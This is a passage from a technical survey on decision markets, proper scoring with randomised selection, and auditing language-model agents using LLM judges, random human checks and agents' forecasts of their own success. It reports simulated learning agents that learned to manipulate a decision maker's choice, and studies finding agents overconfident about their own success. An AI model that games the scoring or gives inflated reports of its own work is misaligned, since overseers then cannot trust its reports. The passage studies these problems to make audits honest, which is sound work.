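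*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, the solar market is void, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 on the quadratic score, another strictly proper rule. By the expert's own estimate, the company then has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5.

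### Dividing by the selection probability

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) showed how to remove this incentive. The decision maker gives every action a positive probability, draws one at random, and divides the score for that action by the probability of drawing it.

Let s be any strictly proper score, q(a) the forecast for action a, and p(a) the probability of choosing it. The probabilities can depend on the forecasts in any way, provided that none is ever zero. The expected score is

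Σₐ p(a) · [1/p(a)] · E[s(q(a), outcome of a)] = Σₐ E[s(q(a), outcome of a)].

The selection probabilities cancel, as they do in the proof that the audit is unbiased, so the forecaster can influence which action is chosen but can't gain by it. Each remaining term contains the forecast for only one action, and the honest forecast is better for that term than any other, so honesty is best overall.

The table gives the forecaster's expected score under three schemes. In the last two, the company funds the project with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

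| Scheme | Honest forecasts | A reported as 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Always fund the higher forecast, plain score | −0.67 | −0.20 |
| Randomise, plain score | −0.63 | −0.37 |
| Randomise, score divided by probability | −0.87 | −2.15 |

Randomising alone isn't enough, because the company checks the false forecast for A only a tenth of the time. Dividing the forecast's score by that probability makes each check count ten times as much.

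In a market, the company applies the same division to each expert's payment for improving a forecast. The expert in the energy example then expects to earn 2/9 for the honest correction, however unlikely the company is to choose solar. Claiming that wind has no chance would reduce the expected payment to about −0.10. The experts can trade without knowing the final selection probabilities, because their expected payments don't depend on them.

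This guarantee covers one forecast at a time. An expert who trades more than once may still gain by first misleading the others and then correcting their mistakes. This can also happen in ordinary prediction markets.

Dividing by the selection probability is equivalent to using the importance weights for a uniform target policy and multiplying by the number of actions. Another target policy would also reward honesty if the auditor fixed it in advance and it gave every action a nonzero probability. The policy "fund whichever project has the higher forecast" wouldn't work as the target, because the forecaster could change it by changing the forecasts. The expected scores would again be −0.67 for honesty and −0.20 for the lie.

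A scoring rule can make honest reporting the uniquely best choice for every expert only if every action has a positive probability of being taken. Suppose the company will never take some action, and two experts disagree only about that action. Any given report then has the same expected score for both experts, so reporting their own beliefs can't be the uniquely best choice for both.

### What honest forecasts cost

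The company must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. In the example, funding B a tenth of the time lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.545. Funding B less often limits this loss but makes the possible payments larger. If the probability of funding B is 0.1, an honest forecaster scores about −30 when the company funds B and B succeeds, which happens one time in 200. If the probability of funding B is 0.01, the score would be about −300.

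Chen and colleagues show how to set the probabilities within a fixed budget. For each action, the decision maker finds the largest total the experts could earn before payments are divided by the action's probability, then divides that total by the budget. The result is the smallest probability that action can have without payments exceeding the budget. Whatever probability remains goes to the preferred action.

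Suppose the market opens at 0.50 for both projects and closes at 0.60 for A and 0.05 for B. Before dividing by the probability of funding each project, the largest payments are ln(0.60/0.50) ≈ 0.18 for A and ln(0.95/0.50) ≈ 0.64 for B. With a budget of 10, the company has to fund B with probability at least 0.064. A budget of 100 lowers this minimum to 0.0064. If the final forecasts are right, the expected payment is about 0.51 in both cases, so the company needs the larger budget only to cover the worst case. If the probability of some action can get arbitrarily close to zero, the possible loss has no limit.

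The forecaster also has to believe that the company will randomise. Once the forecasts are in, the company would rather fund A for certain. Chen and colleagues discuss a manager who promises to risk hiring the slower of two software developers, and conclude that such a promise is "simply not credible". If the forecaster expects the company to always fund whichever option has the higher forecast but still divide the score by 0.9, the expected score is −0.75 for honesty and −0.22 for the lie, so the forecaster again expects to score better by lying.

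The company doesn't have to announce its probabilities in advance. Chen and colleagues (2014) point out that experts only need to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the scores will reflect the probabilities used. A system that lets an auditor repeat its random draws, as Microsoft's Decision Service does, could make this easier to trust.

The method also assumes that the forecaster doesn't care which action the company takes. With the 0.9 and 0.1 probabilities, the forecaster can get B favoured with the smallest loss in expected score by reporting about 0.325 for both projects, with B slightly ahead. This lowers the expected score by 0.39 and raises the probability that the company funds B from 0.1 to 0.9. A forecaster who would gain more than about 0.49 from the company funding B would therefore do better to lie.

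Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies forecasters who have a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster gets a small kickback if the mayor chooses the hall. Boutilier designs payments that, together with the kickback, form a proper score. The score is exactly proper only if the mayor knows how much the forecaster stands to gain. The mayor's problem is easier than the company's because everyone can see whether it rained, wherever the mayor held the ceremony.

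A company that needs only a decision can avoid randomising by asking a single expert to recommend an action. For example, it could pay the expert a fixed share of the profit, so that the expert has a reason to recommend the most profitable action. Chen and colleagues show that honest recommendations are possible for a broad class of preferences. But a recommendation doesn't include a forecast for each action, so an auditor would have no forecasts to check for the actions the expert didn't recommend.

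### Securities and learning agents

Most people who use prediction markets trade securities instead of reporting probabilities. A typical security pays 1 dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30 per cent chance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, adapt this to decisions by paying 1/p dollars for a winning security, where p is the probability with which the action taken was selected. If B's selection probability is 0.1, a security on its success pays 10 dollars if the company funds B and B succeeds, and nothing otherwise. B has a 5 per cent chance of success, so the security has a one-in-200 chance of paying out and is worth 5 cents, the same as an ordinary security on an event with that chance.

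The expected profit from a given change in the forecasts is the same as under the scoring rule, but the risks are different. Buyers pay in advance and can't lose more than they paid, but they lose their money if the company doesn't take the action. Under the scoring rule, they would earn nothing in that case.

In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, a trader moves the forecast for one action from 0.50 to 0.88 and for a second action from 0.50 to 0.27 under the logarithmic rule. The table shows the results of their formulas when the first action is selected with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9.

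| | Trader's largest loss | Market operator's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 14.3 | 5.7 |
| Securities | 2.1 | 17.9 |

The securities protect the trader by moving the risk to the operator. Since traders can buy any number of securities, no fixed reserve is guaranteed to cover the operator's losses. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on some of this risk.

The same scores can train learning agents. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated a decision maker choosing between two urns whose types were hidden, where one type was the desired outcome. Several agents received private signals about the urns and took turns revising the forecasts. Each agent then adjusted its forecasting rule in the direction that raised its expected score. An agent trained this way can learn to misreport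 without understanding the incentive to do so.

When the decision maker randomised and divided the scores by the selection probabilities, the agents quickly learned to forecast accurately. The group learned as efficiently as a single agent that had all the signals. When the decision maker always chose the urn with the better forecast, the agents learned to manipulate the choice, although the resulting decisions were often surprisingly good. A simulation with two urns can't show how often manipulation would be harmless in practice.

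### Agents that test promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) take a different approach to estimates that influence choices. They ask what it means for an agent to choose rationally when it can't work out every consequence of its options. At each decision in a series, the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't estimate rewards for the other options, and the theory doesn't define what those rewards would have been.

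The agent must not overestimate on average in the limit. If eₜ is its estimate and rₜ its reward in round t, the average

(1/T) Σ (eₜ − rₜ)

must eventually stay below any positive number, however small. This average is the signed error under the agent's own choices. The requirement is weak on its own, because an agent that always estimates zero satisfies it whatever it chooses.

A second requirement makes the agent consider rival advice. The theory starts with a set of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have evidence against it from a test set, a set of rounds in which the agent chose the option that the hypothesis recommended. The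 hypothesis's record up to round T is

Σ (rₜ − promiseₜ),

where the sum runs over the rounds of the test set up to T. Across the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall towards minus infinity.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take a certain reward of 0.4 or bet on a distant binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The agent can't calculate these digits in time, and for its purposes they behave like coin flips. An agent that always takes 0.4 and estimates 0.4 never overestimates. But if a hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49, the agent rejects it in every round and so must test it. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test instead of falling.

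The agent therefore has to stop rejecting this hypothesis, so its estimate must be at least 0.49 in all but finitely many rounds. Since the agent must not overestimate, it also has to earn at least 0.49 on average, which requires taking the bet at least 90 per cent of the time. Other hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, which pushes the required share towards 100 per cent. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 for the same bet loses about 0.3 per test, so the agent can keep rejecting it.

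Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it predicts for that option, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that even one with a poor record can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

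Since no hypothesis's balance can fall below zero, the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the hypotheses' total allowance. In one version, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. The average overestimation after 1,000 rounds is then at most about 0.012, whatever the rewards are. The general requirement gives no such bound for a finite log.

These auctions also avoid the problem with projects A and B, because a hypothesis gains nothing by recommending an option just because its reward is easy to predict. A hypothesis that recommends B and promises a reward of 0.05 is accurate on average, but it loses the auction to one that recommends A and promises 0.60.

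### Options the agent doesn't take

The agent must try an option infinitely often if some hypothesis keeps recommending it and promising a higher reward than the agent estimates. With a large set of hypotheses, this covers most options, since one hypothesis may recommend a given option every time and promise a reward of 1. But these trials can become very rare, and the agent may never try an option that no hypothesis promotes in this way.

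The tests don't have to be representative either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the proof, an agent tests hypotheses that recommend defecting, but only in rounds when the other player also defects. It would earn more by defecting against a cooperator, but it never tests those hypotheses in such rounds. An auditor who chose the test rounds at random would get a different result.

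Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice, but they don't think an agent should have to randomise to be rational. They also object to judging an agent by its regret, the gap between its reward and what the best option would have given. In one of their examples, the rewards depend on the probability P that the agent chooses option X. Option X gives 1/4 + P/2, and option Y gives P/4 more. An agent that always chooses X gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because Y would have given 1, while an agent that always chooses Y has no regret but gets only 0.25.

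## Language-model agents: random human checks of scored outcomes

In the examples so far, the system could usually record the reward directly, as a click, a game score or the outcome of a project. Language-model agents use a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug or filling in a web form. Often someone has to read the result to tell whether the agent succeeded. Experts are slow and expensive, so many developers use a second model, called a judge, to score the work. The reward in the log may then be wrong too.

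Suppose an agent fixes bugs by either patching the faulty line (A) or rewriting the whole function (B), and draws B with probability 0.1. B really works half the time. The judge passes every fix that works, but also 40 per cent of those that don't, so it passes 70 per cent of B's fixes. An agent that learned from the judge's marks predicts 0.70 for B. The audit compares that prediction with the same marks and finds no error, although the true signed error is +0.20. If F is the judge's mark and Y is the mark an expert would give, then

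error measured against the judge = true signed error − average of (F − Y).

More judged runs would only make the wrong answer more precise.

### Two lotteries and their combined weight

An auditor can correct errors in the judge's scores by having people check a random sample of the results. The log then involves two random draws, one that selects the agent's action, with probability p, and one that decides whether a person checks the result, with probability φ. The auditor can base φ on anything already in the log, including the judge's score, but must record φ before the second draw.

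Let R be 1 if a person checks the result and 0 otherwise. With human marks alone, each round contributes w(R/φ)(q − Y), so a checked round has a combined weight of

π(a | x) / [ p(a | x) · φ ].

The proof takes one more step than before. If the second draw carries no information about Y beyond what the log already holds, R/φ averages 1 whatever the true result. The selection probabilities then cancel as before, and

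E[w (R/φ)(q − Y)] = Σₐ π(a) · (q(a) − μ(a)),

where μ is now the success rate by the experts' marks. The condition fails if people choose what to check. Customers complain more often about bad fixes, for example, so a sample of complaints would make the agent look worse than it is.

With B and the check each at probability 0.1, a checked rewrite has a weight of 100 under "always B". The judge's marks can reduce the resulting noise:

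estimated signed error = (1/n) Σ w [ q − F − (R/φ)(Y − F) ].

This is the doubly robust idea again, with the judge as the reward model. Statisticians use the term "prediction-powered inference" for combining many model scores with a few human labels. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

In 10,000 runs with one result in ten checked, human marks alone give B's signed error a standard error of 0.054, and adding the judge's marks reduces it to 0.046. Checks of A contain no information about B, so the auditor could reduce the standard error to about 0.017 by using all 1,000 checks on B, which would cover nearly every rewrite.

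*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* keeps the two lotteries separate in this way. After an option is chosen and the judge scores it, the method sets the probability of a human check based on the option, the context and the score, and keeps it at or above a minimum. In the paper's experiments, a human check cost 20 times as much as a judge's score. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests several rules for choosing what to check, including one that favours answers on which judges disagree.

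Random actions and random human checks can't replace each other. Random actions don't reveal the judge's mistakes, and if the agent had always patched, experts could check all 10,000 results and still know nothing about rewrites. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) corrects a judge with a small set of expert labels and tests the correction separately for each policy, but it still requires the logged agent to have visited the situations the new policy would mostly encounter.

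The lotteries also have to continue. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies human comparisons of pairs of models. If people's preferences are noisy and the probability of selecting a pair shrinks to zero, the estimate of how often one model beats the other can't improve at the usual rate, even with a fixed judge.

In many existing logs, actions were not randomised with known probabilities. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out that when users pick their own model, the same traits can affect both their choice and their opinion of the answer. Its method needs a small randomised experiment to supply unbiased outcome labels. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the logging agent's probabilities as unknown and simulates the new agent's runs instead of reweighting the old ones,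 so the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

### Why a fixed correction fails

A cheaper approach is to measure the judge's error rates once and correct every agent's score with them. Let s be the share of real successes that the judge passes, and t the share of real failures that it rejects. The correction is

corrected success rate = (judged success rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Suppose s is 0.9 and t is 0.8. An agent that succeeds half the time gets a judged rate of 0.55, which the formula corrects to 0.50. A second agent also succeeds half the time, but its runs are longer and the judge passes only half of its successes. Its judged rate is 0.35 and its corrected rate is 0.21. An agent with short runs that succeeds only 40 per cent of the time would rank above it.

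Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the general formula. If the agent's true success rate is θ, and the judge's rates on that agent's runs are s* and t*, the bias in a large sample is

[ θ(s* − s) + (1 − θ)(t − t*) ] / (s + t − 1).

Ameur and colleagues cite evidence that these rates vary widely in practice. On a public set of web-agent runs with expert labels, three judges recognised 84 to 88 per cent of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18 to 48 per cent among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues didn't repeat that analysis, and the result doesn't show that length itself caused the difference.

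Scoring each run several times with the judge and taking the majority verdict can miss more successes than scoring it once. If the judge identifies 40 per cent of the successes on long runs in a single attempt, the majority verdict from three independent attempts identifies only 35 per cent.

### The four-agent benchmark

Ameur and colleagues compared the fixed correction with random human checks on a semi-synthetic benchmark of four agents, which they simulated 250 times. The fixed correction used the judge's exact average error rates, so its remaining bias came from applying those rates to agents with different kinds of runs. The intervals were meant to contain the true success rate 95 per cent of the time.

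| Method | Largest bias for any agent | Mean absolute error | Coverage of the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed correction | 0.245 | 0.168 | 0.016 |
| Uniform random checks | below 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.939 |
| Checks aimed at uncertain cases | below 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.950 |

With the fixed correction, only about 16 of the 1,000 intervals contained the true value, and the method never ranked all four agents correctly. The coverage of 0.939 for uniform checks is consistent with a true coverage of 0.95, given chance variation.

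Aiming the checks at uncertain cases didn't help much. In another simulation, uniform checks gave a variance only about 8 per cent above the best possible. A two-stage method that first learned where to check did no better than uniform checks with 20,000 runs, but it removed most of the excess variance with 500,000.

An auditor could instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of run. Ameur and colleagues tried this with 48 kinds, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 expert labels, only 21 per cent of the target agent's runs belonged to kinds with enough labels to estimate both error rates. Even with 4,800 labels, the mean absolute error was 0.077, compared with about 0.02 when 12 per cent of the agent's own runs were randomly checked. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so this comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer labels.

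All these results come from simulations, and Ameur and colleagues say the method still needs testing on real agents with live judges. The method also treats the experts' marks as correct, so a mistake the experts share would remain in the result. The benchmark includes only the second lottery and estimates how often each agent succeeds with the actions it actually takes.

### Monitoring a frozen agent

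Ameur and colleagues also simulated an auditor who recalculates the interval after every run. In 200 simulated sequences of 3,000 runs, ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate at every recalculation in only 53.5 per cent of sequences. A confidence sequence, built by betting against each candidate value, did so in 99.5 per cent, but it was wider on average at the end.

Their guarantee applies to a frozen agent working on independently drawn tasks. The bets test one success rate at a time and are fair only if the agent has that rate in every round. If an update changes the agent's success rate, no single value makes all the bets fair, so an auditor of an agent that keeps learning would need an interval for the running average of the success rate instead.

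Rare checks also slow the betting, because each bet has to be smaller. If the smallest probability of a check is 0.1, one unlucky check can move the total by up to 10, so each bet has to stay below 0.1. If actions are also random, with weights of up to 10, the limit falls to about 0.01.

Tasks can be related even when the agent doesn't change. In one simulation, eight equally good agents attempted 400 tasks from 40 software projects. A test that treated the tasks as independent wrongly found some agents better than others 18.8 per cent of the time. Treating each project as a unit reduced this to 3.5 per cent.

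### A trading agent without a lottery

*Agent Policy-Value Audit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined a trading agent whose log had neither lottery. Before each of 723 company earnings announcements, the agent and a fixed rule each chose to bet on a rise in the share price (long), bet on a fall (short) or hold nothing (flat). The later price shows what every position would have earned, provided that the agent's own trades don't move the market. The auditor can therefore compare the agent with the rule without weights or a judge.

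Before trading costs, the agent earned 15.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more per announcement than the rule. The 95 per cent interval ran from −45.2 to +69.2, so the agent may have had no real advantage.

The researchers also tested whether the agent had picked the right announcements. It changed 310 of the rule's positions, 294 of them from flat to long. Shares that the rule left alone gained 67 basis points on average, so even buying them at random would have made money. The researchers therefore kept the number of each type of change fixed and reassigned the changes at random among the eligible announcements. These reassignments earned an average of 25.8 basis points per announcement. The agent's own choices earned 10.6 basis points less than that, which put them at the 32nd percentile of the random reassignments.

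The agent made its own choices, whereas a randomised log records choices drawn at random. The researchers assume that an unskilled agent would be equally likely to place its changes on any eligible announcement. Suppose half of the flat shares were volatile and gained 100 basis points on average, while the rest gained 34. An agent that always chose volatile shares would beat the random benchmark by 33 basis points per change, even if it knew nothing about particular announcements.

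Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated unskilled agents. When the assumption held, the method wrongly classed 5.3 per cent of them as skilled, compared with 11.6 per cent for a test that ignored the mix of changes. When the simulated agents favoured certain kinds of firm, the method's rate fell to between 1.3 and 2.0 per cent. The method was therefore too cautious with these data, but it could find too much skill in a market where the favoured firms did better.

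Without the assumption, the −10.6 still describes how the agent's choices compared with shuffled ones, but the test can't support a conclusion about skill. Even with the assumption, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting skill only if it were worth about 142 basis points per changed position, so the study can't rule out a smaller but useful ability.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

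A language-model agent can also state its chance of success, which gives the auditor another value estimate to check. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared such forecasts with results, but none randomised the agent's actions with recorded probabilities. Most had the agents attempt every task, so that each forecast had a result.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 randomly chosen programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. At different stages, another copy of each model estimated the chance of success. The table shows the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

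| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the attempt | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| Three quarters of the way through | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After the attempt | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After the attempt, when told to look for bugs | +26 | +40 | +20 |

After the attempts, the average forecasts were 73, 77 and 61 per cent. Claude's confidence fell during the attempts, but slightly more on the tasks it solved than on those it failed, so the one underestimate in the table wasn't a sign of better judgement.

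Some agents report their own success. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents that operate a computer. When the stronger agent claimed success, it was right 80.7 per cent of the time, but it solved 80.3 per cent of all the tasks, so its claims added almost no information. The weaker agent's claims were right only 44.9 per cent of the time, but they were more informative because it solved only 31.3 per cent of the tasks.

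An agent may test its work thoroughly and still be overconfident if the real conditions differ from its tests. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, with eight attempts at each. Software scored the results on hidden cases, without a language-model judge. All 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average, and their 80 per cent intervals contained the true score only 55 per cent of the time. The models expected to score only about 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples they could see, but they scored about 18 points lower.

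Not all models are overconfident. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose 415 small experiments based on recent research papers, forecast whether each would meet a stated threshold, and rank them. Four models' forecasts were too high on average, but those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. The mean squared error of the forecasts was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for predicting the average success rate every time. The agents weren't measurably more accurate than a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals.

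Kanke had a separate agent attempt every experiment, including those ranked last. The first choices met their thresholds 47 per cent of the time and the last choices 29 per cent, so a record of first choices alone would have overstated the overall success rate. Models carried out and audited the experiments, and no human checked them.

Auditors can use an agent's stated confidence without assuming it is accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses it to divide answers into groups for human checking, then estimates overall accuracy from the checks, accounting for each group's size and how the auditor sampled it.

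An agent's forecasts can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models sequences of nine programming contracts, chosen so that each model could solve about half. The model decided which contracts to accept, and it earned 1 dollar for each success and lost 1 dollar for each failure. All the models remained overconfident, though some learned to decline more contracts after failures.

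The researchers also knew whether each model could have solved the contracts it declined, but an employer would see results only for the contracts the model accepted. To check the forecasts for declined contracts, the employer could assign some of them at random, with a recorded probability. If a judge marked the work, people would also need to check a random sample of the results. A declined contract assigned with probability 0.1 and checked with probability 0.2 would then have a weight of 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50.
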